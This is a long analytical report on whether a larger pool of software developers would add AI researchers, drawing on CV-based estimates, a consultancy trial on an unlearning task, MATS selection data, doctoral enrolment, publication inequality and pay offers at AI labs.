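The same acceptance gives an employee of a giant firm a 1 per cent chance of being qualified and an employee of a small firm a 54 per cent chance. The actual model used the pattern of all six verdicts, so unanimous agreement could shift the odds further, but the prior still had a large influence and accounts for part of the contrast between small and giant firms. The CVs still pulled the estimate well below the prior in every size class.

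Schons and colleagues also ran the method on AI companies, where the right answer is clearly a large number. It found only 9 qualified people among Anthropic's 2,000 employees. They attribute this to having only keyword counts for Anthropic, with no language model assessments of CVs, and to using priors suited to consultancies. The priors look like the bigger problem, because the results were also too low for companies where language models did assess the CVs. The three models classified 397, 454 and 845 of OpenAI's roughly 6,500 employees as qualified, yet the combined estimate was 96. For Google DeepMind, they classified between 1,285 and 1,803 people as qualified, and the combined estimate was 237.

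If the priors for consultancies are also too low, the true total could be several times 1,121. Missing data also make the total uncertain. The team used language models to read about 250,000 profiles, at most 8 per cent of the workforce. For most of the giant firms, the team had to simulate individual verdicts from keyword counts. It then halved the result, because the simulation gave higher numbers than real CVs where both were available.

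If 1 in 2,900 of JetBrains' 20.8 million professional developers had these skills, there would be about 7,000 such people worldwide, or between 1,600 and 20,000 using the ends of the interval. This is almost certainly too low, since people with them can usually earn more at a technology company than at a consultancy. But ten times as many would still be only 70,000, or about one developer in 300.

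### A test on a real research task

CVs are weak evidence of ability, so Schons and colleagues also gave some firms a real task. They approached 97 companies, more than half from outside the 403. Twenty applied, and eight completed a trial in July and August 2025. Each firm assigned the equivalent of two full-time people for three days. The teams had to implement a method that makes a language model forget, in stages, part of what it has learned, and add it to an existing research codebase.

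Two machine learning researchers scored the results, mainly on technical correctness and on how rigorous and repeatable the experiments were. Three firms scored over 90 per cent and were recommended for AI safety work. Two scored between 50 and 70 per cent and were recommended conditionally, and the other three were not recommended. The firms' prices ranged from nothing to $350 an hour.

Five successes out of eight show that some consultancies can do this work. They don't show how common such consultancies are, because the eight had volunteered and then passed an interview. They also don't test the estimate of 1,121, because the team didn't compare individual results with individual CVs.

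The team gave the same task to agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with eight runs each. All scored between 30 and 40 per cent, and only a few completed any of the unlearning. Both models date from August 2025, so the result doesn't show what newer agents can do.

Even the most competent firms, which could carry out a project to a high standard, preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the outcomes and be responsible for the direction of the research.

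### Which skills transfer from software engineering

Much of what the trial tested is ordinary engineering. A good software developer can already build a program from a specification, find a bug in unfamiliar code and run a job across many machines. That last skill, distributed systems, is directly useful for training large models. Diagnosing problems in a training run takes extra knowledge, but a developer can practise it alone on a small model and soon see whether a fix worked.

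Research taste, the skill of choosing questions and experiments worth pursuing, is harder to practise alone. A researcher may spend months on a poor question before realising it was poor, while an experienced supervisor can point this out in the first week.

The best data on how software engineering and research skills relate come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors from frontier labs and research groups. MATS (2026) analysed five cohorts of applicants to improve its selection. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS based half of each empirical research track applicant's score on research skills, 35 per cent on technical execution and 15 per cent on soft skills. Software engineering made up 30 per cent of technical execution, or about a tenth of the total score.

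Applicants to earlier cohorts had taken a standard industry coding test, and MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared their scores with admission decisions and later mentor ratings. In three cohorts, the test predicted admission fairly well. When an admitted applicant was paired at random with a rejected one, the admitted applicant had the higher score 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But among fellows, coding scores had almost no relation to their mentors' ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

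This doesn't mean that researchers can do without programming, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, most of whom could code well. The result is like finding that height doesn't predict success among professional basketball players, all of whom are tall. Each cohort also had only 57 to 71 fellows with both scores, too few to rule out a modest positive relation. The sensible reading is that researchers need a certain level of programming ability, beyond which other things decide how well the research goes.

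MATS has changed its view of coding tests. After its winter 2023–24 programme, it planned to screen more applicants for software engineering. The 2026 analysis recommended dropping the standard coding test or giving it less weight. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS still assesses technical implementation in its empirical track, alongside a test of research taste.

Other parts of the application predicted performance only a little better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that everything known about applicants together explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. Some of that is probably chance, because each cohort had so few fellows. MATS attributes much of the unexplained variation to the project and to how well fellow and mentor suit each other. If so, much of what makes a new researcher productive can't be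 found at the application stage, and a larger pool of programmers to choose from would help less than it seems.

### Doctorates and master's degrees

The traditional way to get supervised practice is a doctorate. The Computing Research Association surveys computing departments in the United States and Canada every year. Its *Doctoral Programs* reports that in 2025 the surveyed departments received 47,267 applications, made 5,955 offers (about 13 per cent) and enrolled 3,140 students. A candidate's chance of getting in somewhere is much better than 13 per cent, because most people apply to several departments. If everyone sent six applications (an invented number), there would have been about 7,900 candidates, and 40 per cent of them would have enrolled.

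The same departments had 19,052 doctoral students, six times the year's intake, which suggests that students stay for about six years. They awarded 2,198 doctorates in 2025. AI and machine learning were the most common specialties, but many of these graduates work on other parts of computing. Among graduates of American departments whose employment is known, 62 per cent went to industry, though not necessarily to research jobs, and 32 per cent went to academia. Under 1 per cent were unemployed.

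Departments that reported in both 2024 and 2025 awarded 27,515 master's degrees in 2025, about 13 times the number of doctorates, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. A master's usually takes one or two years, and many programmes consist mostly of courses, so graduates may have done little supervised research. Schons and colleagues made the same distinction when they told the language models to look for an advanced degree in machine learning that included research on how models are built, not merely on applications.

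### Residencies, fellowships and direct hiring

Frontier labs have their own, shorter training programmes. In April 2022, OpenAI started a six-month residency for researchers and engineers who weren't yet working on AI. Residents work on active projects with OpenAI's teams, while the earlier programmes it replaced relied more on a curriculum. The company takes about 30 residents a year and pays them at an annual rate of $210,000, according to Lazarus (2025), in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*. Many come from fields such as physics or neuroscience. OpenAI offers a permanent job to nearly every resident who does well, and by July 2025 everyone with an offer had accepted.

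OpenAI doesn't ask residents for a degree, but it expects them to be as good at mathematics and programming as its permanent staff. The residency therefore suits people who have those skills but lack experience in AI.

Anthropic's fellowship is larger and lasts four months. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65 per cent have published work from it and over 35 per cent of past fellows have joined the company full-time. Applicants need neither a doctorate nor experience in machine learning. Fellows choose from projects proposed by mentors and help shape the one they pick. In its call for applications due in January 2026, Anthropic said that over 80 per cent of fellows had produced papers. The newer figure may be lower because cohorts were less selective or less productive, or simply because it includes fellows whose papers weren't out yet.

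MATS's *Summer 2026* programme was its largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. About 2,200 people applied, so roughly 1 in 18 got a place. The Cooperative AI Foundation's similar fellowship for doctoral students is about as selective, with 240 applications for 14 places (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). The main MATS programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and fellows who show promise can apply to extend it by 6 to 12 months. About 80 per cent of those who apply get the extension, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

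MATS says 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni now work on AI alignment, transparency and security. Its analysts caution that an alumni survey they used in 2025 was voluntary and overrepresented successful people. MATS also asked its summer 2023 participants what they might otherwise have done that summer, allowing several answers. Fifty per cent chose independent research, 46 per cent studying on their own and 41 per cent working at a technology company, so some of them would probably have become researchers anyway. A fairer test would compare, after two years, the careers of the 120 applicants who received offers for summer 2026 with those of the 63 on the waiting list.

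Some software engineers skip all of this and join a lab directly, but there is little public data on how many. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the labs' vacancies in early March 2026. Research accounted for 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI, compared with about 30 per cent at each for sales and related work. OpenAI's 21 vacancies in chip development were 3 per cent of its total, which implies about 700 vacancies, around 50 of them in research. The number of research posts open to outsiders at any one time is small, although one advertisement can lead to several hires or to none, and an engineer who joins in another role may move into research later.

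The table compares these routes. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Route | Entrants | Share accepted | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, US and Canada, 2025 | 3,140 | 13% of applications | About 6 years | 62% to industry, 32% to academia (US graduates with known jobs) |
| Master's degree in computing, 2025 | 19,282 | – | 1–2 years | 27,515 degrees awarded |
| OpenAI Residency | About 30 a year | – | 6 months | Job offers for nearly all who do well |
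| Anthropic fellowship | Over 200 since early 2025 | – | 4 months | Over 65% published; over 35% joined Anthropic |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | 5% | 10–12 weeks, up to a year more for some | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field |
| Direct hiring, OpenAI, March 2026 | About 50 open research roles | – | No prior training | – |

### Are applicants, compute or mentors the scarcest?

Doctoral programmes have plenty of applicants. At 63 departments that the Computing Research Association tracks from year to year, doctoral applications rose by 78 per cent between 2022 and 2025, from about 19,900 to 35,500. Those departments took in 1,446 new computer science doctoral students in 2025, down from a peak of 1,714 in 2021. Part of the rise may come from candidates applying to more programmes, and visa problems may have kept some admitted students away. But if a shortage of applicants had been limiting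 enrolment, a rise this large should have increased it.

MATS concluded that its applicant pool limits the quality of its cohorts more than its selection method does. But it also put 63 people on its waiting list, half the number it offered places, so it could have grown by 50 per cent with people it had seriously considered.

Computing power is a large part of these programmes' cost, but a funder can buy it. For summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a stipend of $15,000 and $12,000 for compute. For winter 2027, the stipend is $19,200 and the compute budget has doubled to $24,000, which would come to $2.9 million for a cohort of 120. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month for compute, or $60,000 over four months. These budgets pay for experiments on existing models, and Anthropic's fellows mostly use open-source models and public interfaces. Learning to train models at the scale of a frontier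 lab would cost far more, and few people can learn this outside such a lab.

Mentors also wanted more scholars than MATS had places for, at least in one cohort. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and wanted 223 scholars in total, but MATS expected to take 80 scholars. It could turn mentors away and choose the research directions that experts rated highest. Money, office space and staff evidently limited the program more than mentors' willingness did. MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year to increase its capacity.

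Mentors are a stricter limit in universities. The median department awarded 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025, or about one doctoral graduate per professor every two years. Departments could assign more students to each professor, but each student would get less attention. They could also hire more professors, but those professors must first earn doctorates themselves. Training also takes time from mentors' own research. A lab that assigned a tenth of its senior researchers' time to teaching would produce somewhat less research now but have more researchers later.

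Funded places with good supervisors are therefore the scarcest resource. A larger developer population increases the number of applicants for these places but not the number of places. It can still raise the quality of those admitted, because programmes can be more selective, but the MATS data suggest that programmes aren't very good at predicting which applicants will do best.

### Enrolment, junior hiring and the training lag

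The queue may get shorter in the United States, where fewer students are enrolling in computer science. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports in its conclusion that the number of new computer science students fell by 12.9 per cent at bachelor's level, 10.3 per cent at master's level and 15.0 per cent at doctoral level. Total enrolment in computer science master's programmes fell by about 26 per cent in a year. National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer science enrollment is cooling*, which covers a wider range of colleges, reports that computer science enrolment fell by between 3.6 and 14.0 per cent in autumn 2025, depending on the type of programme, with the largest fall at graduate level. Total college enrolment grew by 1.0 per cent that autumn.

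Some of these students have moved to related subjects. Across all computing majors in 95 departments, the Association found 1.2 per cent more new bachelor's students in 2025 than in 2024. Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* reports another of the Association's surveys, in which computer science enrolment for 2025–26 fell at 62 per cent of 130 universities, while AI programmes grew at 56 per cent of institutions. Students who switch from general computer science to an AI degree do not reduce AI research capacity and may increase it.

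The fall in master's enrollment looks more serious and has continued. *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (The EDU Ledger, 2026) links the latest decline, which covers all subjects, to limits on federal student loans, the cost of study and uncertainty about technology careers in the age of AI.

Hiring for entry-level software developers has also slowed, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026), and senior roles made up most of the recent growth in American software vacancies. Many developers use junior jobs to learn to work on large systems and find faults in other people's code, the skills that transfer best to AI research. The slowdown could leave AI labs with fewer experienced engineers to recruit in five years.

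So far the number of computing graduates has fallen only at master's level, by 4.4 per cent in 2025. Bachelor's degrees rose by 11.9 per cent that year and doctorates by 14.4 per cent, because these graduates had started during the boom of the early 2020s. The numbers of degrees and new students can move in opposite directions for years.

The boom of 2021 gives a sense of how long it takes for a larger intake to become more researchers. In the Association's 63 departments, the number of new computer science doctoral students rose from about 1,230 in 2020 to 1,714 in 2021, an increase of roughly 490. Suppose that 10 per cent of those extra students finish after four years, 30 per cent after five and 30 per cent after six, and that the rest leave without a doctorate. Suppose also that half of the graduates specialise in AI and that 60 per cent of those take research posts. (All of these shares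 are invented.)

| Year | Extra doctorates | Extra AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 49 | 15 |
| 2026 | 146 | 44 |
| 2027 | 146 | 44 |
| **Total** | **341** | **about 100** |

Under these assumptions, 490 more students lead to about 100 more AI researchers, nearly all five or six years later. By 2025, when the first of them graduated, the departments' intake had fallen back to 1,446. The actual number of doctorates these departments awarded rose by 187 that year, so either many students finish sooner than assumed or intake had also grown before 2020.

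A teenager who takes up programming because of today's AI boom is even further from doing AI research. One who starts a bachelor's degree in autumn 2026 and goes straight on to a doctorate would finish around 2036.

Experienced engineers can make the change much faster. Applications for the winter 2027 MATS cohort closed on 6 September 2026, and the programme starts on 19 January 2027. Someone who applied in summer 2026 could finish by spring 2027, or by early 2028 with a full extension. Publications take longer. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 57 of the 75 fellows in the two sixth-round cohorts had published at least one paper by about two years after the first of them took part, compared with 12 of the 87 fellows in the ninth round after about six months.

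## How much depends on a small number of exceptional researchers?

Exceptional researchers contribute a disproportionate share of research, but ordinary researchers still write most of the papers. In 2025, the most prolific 0.8 per cent of computer science authors on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before or instead of formally publishing them, wrote about 11 per cent of the papers there. Important ideas probably come from an even more concentrated group, but nobody has a good way to count them.

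Headcount can mislead when researchers differ greatly in output. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, one of whom produces as much as 50 of the others (an invented ratio). Hiring ten more ordinary researchers would raise the lab's output by 7 per cent, while hiring a second exceptional one would raise it by 34 per cent. So the effect of a larger developer population depends partly on how many exceptional researchers it includes.

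### Inequality among authors

In 1926 Alfred Lotka found a regular pattern in how many papers scientists publish, now known as Lotka's law:

number of authors with n papers ∝ 1 ÷ n^a

Lotka's exponent, a, was about 2, which implies that for every 100 authors with one paper, 25 have two and one has ten. In this heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution, or bell curve. Height is roughly normally distributed, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, but many scientists publish ten times as much as the average.

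The exponent is hard to estimate. *Federated Learning for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) analysed papers on a way for drones to train a shared model without pooling their data. Identifying authors by name gave 2,820 people and an exponent of 2.33. Identifying them by their Scopus database ID numbers gave 4,095 people and an exponent of 3.15, because many names belonged to more than one person. For every 10,000 authors with one paper, the first exponent implies 47 with ten papers and the second implies 7.

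*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured inequality in output across all of computer science on arXiv, dividing the credit for each paper equally among its authors. The number of authors nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, to about 309,000. Of these, 2,512 (0.8 per cent) had credit for more than four papers in 2025, and together they wrote 11 per cent of the papers. Authors above the same threshold wrote about 7 per cent in 2021, so output has become more concentrated as the field has grown.

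New authors were mostly among the less prolific. People who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv after 2021 made up two-thirds of the authors in 2025 but wrote 44 per cent of the papers. They averaged a third of a paper each, compared with almost one for people who had published in both years. Only 242 of the 2,512 most prolific authors had posted nothing in 2021. This suggests that a larger pool of authors doesn't quickly produce more top performers, though four years is a short time to build a research group. Many of the newcomers also had earlier research experience, since about three-quarters of people posting their first computer science paper on arXiv have already published elsewhere.

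### What papers, citations and patents measure

Counts of papers are a poor measure of who had the ideas. The average computer science paper on arXiv had 2.6 authors in 2010–2012 and 4.75 in 2023–2025. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) found a similar trend over a longer period, with the share of two-author papers falling from 24 per cent in 1991 to 12 per cent in 2024. If every author gets full credit, the head of a large group looks prolific just by being named on every paper. Dividing the credit equally gives too little to the person who thought of the method, who gets the same share as the person who checked the tables.

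Citations measure influence better, but they also favor fashionable topics and take years to accumulate. A common summary is the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found a median of about 10 in each of five subfields, with few researchers reaching 50. The h-index understates inequality, since a researcher whose only paper changed the field has an h-index of 1. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) measured how unequally citations were spread across papers at leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. NeurIPS, one of the largest, was often among the most unequal. At most of the conferences, inequality was lowest around 2019–2021 and then rose.

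To patent an invention, a company must describe it publicly in exchange for legal protection. A lab that wants to keep a training method secret won't patent it or publish a paper about it, so counts of patents and papers omit some of the most valuable work in AI.

Researchers' output can also differ for reasons other than ability. *Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix* (2025) found high inequality among authors at computing conferences and suggested a lack of resources and bad incentives as possible causes. If the top authors hold their positions because they have the most students and computing power, more programmers would increase competition for those positions without creating more of them.

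### What a larger pool adds at the top

Suppose that differences in skill matter, and that new developers have the same distribution of skill as existing ones. If 1 in 741 existing developers is good enough for some job, so is 1 in 741 new ones. A pool 50 per cent larger then has 50 per cent more qualified people, whatever that distribution is.

If skill is normally distributed, a larger pool of people raises the skill of its best member by much less. The best of a million people is typically 4.83 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1.5 million is typically 4.91 above (about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average). On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the top score would rise by about one point.

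Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the highest output grows faster, in proportion to the size of the pool raised to the power 1 ÷ (a − 1), where a is the distribution's exponent. With Lotka's exponent of 2, making the pool 50 per cent larger raises the highest output by 50 per cent. The two exponents from the drone papers give increases of 36 and 21 per cent, so the method of identifying authors alone changes the result substantially.

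Newcomers may be weaker on average, because the people with the most aptitude for programming probably took it up first. Suppose their average is half a standard deviation lower, with the same spread. A bar three standard deviations above the existing average is then 3.5 above theirs:

existing developers above the bar: P(Z > 3) = 0.00135

newcomers above the bar: P(Z > 3.5) = 0.00023

Newcomers qualify about 17 per cent as often as people already in the pool, so enlarging the pool by 50 per cent increases the number of qualified people by only about 9 per cent (0.5 × 17). A higher standard would make this increase smaller.

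| Bar, in standard deviations above the existing average | Existing developers above it | Newcomers' rate relative to existing developers | Extra qualified people from a pool 50% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 42% | 21% |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 17% | 9% |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 11% | 5% |

In the IT consultancies that Schons and colleagues studied, 1 in 2,900 employees was qualified for technical AI safety work. If skill were normally distributed, the threshold for qualifying would be about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and adding 50 per cent more staff of the weaker kind would increase the number of qualified people by 7 per cent.

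Weaker newcomers are at less of a disadvantage when output follows a heavy-tailed distribution. If they produce 20 per cent less than existing developers at every level and the exponent is 3.15, they pass a high bar 62 per cent as often, no matter how high it is.

The assumption about spread matters even more. If the distribution stays normal and the newcomers' average stays lower, but their spread is 20 per cent wider, they pass the bar of three standard deviations 31 per cent more often than existing developers. We can therefore infer little from the lower average about how many newcomers are exceptional.

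### Talent from poorer countries

A wider spread is plausible if the newcomers include talented people who previously had no chance to learn programming. The best evidence on such talent comes from mathematics. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) tracked 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, between 1981 and 2000, and matched them to records of their doctorates, papers and citations. Everyone in a given year attempts the same six problems for up to 42 points, which makes teenage talent comparable across countries.

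Even in this select group, small differences in score predicted later research output. Each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematics papers and 4.3 per cent more citations, after allowing for country and year. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as a graduate of a top-ten doctoral programme. That ratio is based on few people, since only about nine contestants (0.2 per cent) won the prize.

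Contestants from low-income countries did much less research than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. They were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and they had about 29 per cent fewer publications and 43 per cent fewer citations (the paper reports these as 34 and 56 per cent, which are differences in logarithms). If contestants from low- and middle-income countries had been as productive as those from high-income countries, the whole group would have published about 10 per cent more papers and received 17 per cent more citations.

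Agarwal and Gaule can't say why the gap exists. Contestants from poorer countries may have trained harder for the olympiad, so that the same score reflects less ability, or they may have needed to earn money sooner. Many other talented people in poorer countries never reach the contest. High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's people but 64 per cent of the gold medallists.

The number of developers is growing fast in some poorer regions, such as South Asia. Cost or distance had probably kept some of these newcomers out, so they may not be weaker than earlier developers. But the olympiad contestants had already proved their ability and still did less research. Learning to program may not improve such people's chances of getting a research post.

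### What happens when a star scientist dies

Stars may also make their colleagues more productive. This is hard to measure because stars tend to choose good colleagues. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, avoided this problem by studying sudden deaths. From 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, they picked 112 who had died unexpectedly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They compared these stars' coauthors with similar coauthors of stars who were still alive.

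After a star's death, the coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover. Each star had an average of 47 coauthors in the data, so their combined loss was roughly the work of two to four people, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. Coauthors who worked on similar topics lost more. Coauthors of stars with good connections to the main funding agency did not lose more, which suggests that coauthors lost a source of ideas rather than an influential contact.

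A later study of the same kind, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, found that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published more. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015), which describes the working paper, puts the increase at 8 per cent. The outsiders' papers were especially likely to be highly cited, and many came from people new to the field. A dominant scientist apparently discourages some good competitors, so the field loses less from a star's death than the star's collaborators do.

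Both studies cover academic medicine. AI labs usually lose star researchers to rivals, where they keep producing ideas. The field therefore loses even less than in those studies, though the old employer may lose a lot.

### Pay for top researchers

Pay offers are a rough guide to what an employer expects to gain or lose. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering OpenAI researchers signing bonuses of $100 million (Nolan, 2025). *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees the figure was total pay for some new hires. Even as total pay, $100 million is nearly six times the median for chief executives of large American companies, which is $17.1 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

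Other reported offers were higher. Fortune (2025) described packages of up to $300 million over four years, and one of $200 million for Ruoming Pang, formerly of Apple. The largest was offered to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. It could have reached $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and a strong share price, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Tulloch turned it down, then joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms.

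High pay extends beyond star researchers. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), or about $6 billion in total. Many of those employees do no research, so the average partly reflects the company's sharply rising valuation.

A researcher can be worth a very large pay offer without being much better than other researchers. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power and one researcher can make it 1 per cent more productive. That researcher is worth $100 million a year to the company. Wei Xiaokang, a former head of recruitment at the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Meituan, makes the same argument in 凤凰网's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”* (2026). Wei considers 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) "not expensive" for a top researcher when training a model can cost tens of billions of yuan. As computing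 budgets grow, the best researchers' pay can rise even if the gap in ability between the best and the next best stays the same.

### Were the labs buying ability, secrets or speed?

Companies may also pay for what a person knows about a rival. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, argues that labs are buying "recipes", such as how to mix training data and which tricks work. Researchers learn these from expensive failures and take them to their next employer. The report credits Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, with a quick breakthrough that became the basis of ByteDance's video model Seedance. Some candidates reveal their team's methods during job interviews.

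If recipes are the scarce resource, more programmers won't help much, because few people can learn them outside a frontier lab. A headhunter told 36Kr that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The number of people who can program has little effect on that figure, which depends on how many such projects there have been.

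Secrets can't explain all of the high pay, though. According to the same report, each big Chinese company pays dozens of new graduates 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or more. Some learned a few recipes as interns, but they know much less than a rival's senior staff, so the companies must be paying partly for promise. Secrets go out of date in a year but ability mostly doesn't, so a cleaner test would compare the pay of researchers who move straight to a rival with the pay of those who must first wait out a year-long non-compete agreement.

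Meta also had reason to pay for speed, because it was trying to catch up after a lukewarm reception for its Llama 4 model. By September 2026, it had released competitive models again. Tulloch delayed leaving until Meta had launched its new model family, Muse, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. Over one year, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. If Meta recovered with no net growth in research staff, the number of researchers can't have been the main reason. The main reason could have been the quality of the new recruits or Meta's heavy spending on computing power.

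宁明亮Seerning reads the offers as a defensive premium, set by how much the buyer would lose if a competitor hired the person. Pay would then depend on how many rich companies are bidding, and recent changes in China support this. According to Wei, doctoral graduates with no experience could earn 3 to 4 million yuan in 2023 and 2024, when many companies were building large models. By 2026 only a few of them were left, and Wei thought there was a surplus even among the top 100 specialists. The specialists' skills can't have changed that much in two years. Wei still thinks that people who can open up a new direction are scarce, and companies are still competing for senior staff. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team within a year, about 30 of them for Tencent.

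Investors' reaction to a departure also gives a rough estimate of what a group of star researchers is worth. On 5 August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three well-known colleagues left to start a company. Shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, closed 4 per cent lower, a loss of about $180 billion, according to 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026). That would be $45 billion per person, which is hard to believe, and other news may have contributed to the fall. Google reorganised the leadership of its AI division on the same day, and its next flagship model was already late, as 华尔街见闻's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4* points out. Alphabet also invested in the new company, so it kept a share in the four researchers' future work.

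### Large teams, simultaneous discovery and unknown recruits

Exceptional researchers can't build a modern AI model alone. Someone has to prepare the data, keep thousands of chips running and find out why a training run has failed. Most of this is engineering, so a large supply of competent developers is useful even if none of them are exceptional. The average AI paper on arXiv had 87 per cent more authors in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2012. Meta, which made some of the largest offers to individuals, also had an Applied AI unit of 6,500 people, though it didn't always use them well. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes elite engineers whom the company had drafted to label data, in a reorganisation that Meta's own technology chief called "atrocious".

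Several people often reach the same idea at about the same time, which makes any one of them less essential. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. On the same day in January 2025, two Chinese labs, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released models they had trained in similar ways to reason at length before answering. Both built on OpenAI's demonstration a few months earlier that such models worked. Still, if either team had lost its best researcher, the world would probably have had the method anyway.

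DeepSeek is also the best-known example of a strong lab built largely from unknown recruits. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the people behind its V2 model were mostly recent graduates, doctoral students on internships and others a few years out of university. Though unknown, many came from China's most selective universities. DeepSeek's success suggests that more people are capable of frontier research than are famous for it, and that a lab can find them if it is willing to hire on promise. Other labs may be less willing. Wei says that in 2026 some Chinese graduates with papers at top conferences and internships at leading model developers struggled even to get an interview.

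## If more people are trained, does more research get done?

Training more people produces more research only if someone employs them to do it. The number of research jobs depends on the budgets of companies, universities and labs.

If the number of posts is fixed, a newcomer who gets one takes it from somebody else, and competition for posts pushes pay down. If the number of qualified people is fixed, an employer with more money can only hire researchers away from other employers, which pushes pay up. Total research changes little in either case.

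Most labour markets lie between these extremes, and two elasticities describe them. Let d be the percentage by which employers cut posts when pay rises by 1 per cent, and s the percentage by which more people want to do research when pay rises by 1 per cent. For small changes:

growth in employed researchers = (d × growth in supply + s × growth in demand) ÷ (d + s)

growth in pay = (growth in demand − growth in supply) ÷ (d + s)

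Growth in supply means that more people are able and willing to do research at any given pay, and growth in demand means that employers want more researchers at any given pay. Suppose 1,000 researchers earn $200,000 each, and either supply or demand grows by 10 per cent. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Market | 10% more supply | 10% more demand |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed posts (d = 0, s = 1) | 1,000 researchers at $182,000 | 1,100 researchers at $220,000 |
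| Fixed supply (d = 1, s = 0) | 1,100 researchers at $182,000 | 1,000 researchers at $220,000 |
| Both adjust (d = 1, s = 1) | 1,049 researchers at $191,000 | 1,049 researchers at $210,000 |

If 1 per cent more developers meant 1 per cent more qualified people, pass-through would equal d ÷ (d + s), where d is how strongly the number of posts responds to pay and s is how strongly the supply of qualified people does. Pass-through would be zero if the number of posts were fixed, 1 if supply did not respond to pay, and 0.5 if both responded equally.

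### More money for the same scientists

Research spending is the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay, plus the cost of equipment. Romer (2001) pointed out in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that a subsidy can therefore raise spending without adding researchers. A firm that receives a grant can hire more scientists, but if the total number of scientists is fixed, other firms must have fewer.

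Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data to estimate how federal research spending affects scientists' pay. During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, this spending rose by 11 per cent relative to the size of the economy. By Goolsbee's estimates, which Romer reports, the increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent. If research budgets in those fields had also grown by 11 per cent, about half of the new money would have gone to higher pay. That figure is rough, because defence budgets probably grew faster than the average and the government paid for only part of the research.

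Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Subsidies raise researchers' salaries, and firms without government money have to pay the higher salaries too, so some of them do less research. These are short-run effects, since it takes years to train a physicist. Romer calls the data crude.

Extra money can also buy equipment. Romer thought this mattered little, because equipment made up only 5 to 7 per cent of research spending at American universities. Frontier AI labs spend a far larger share on computing power, so a bigger budget can help them do more research even if they can't find more people.

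### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

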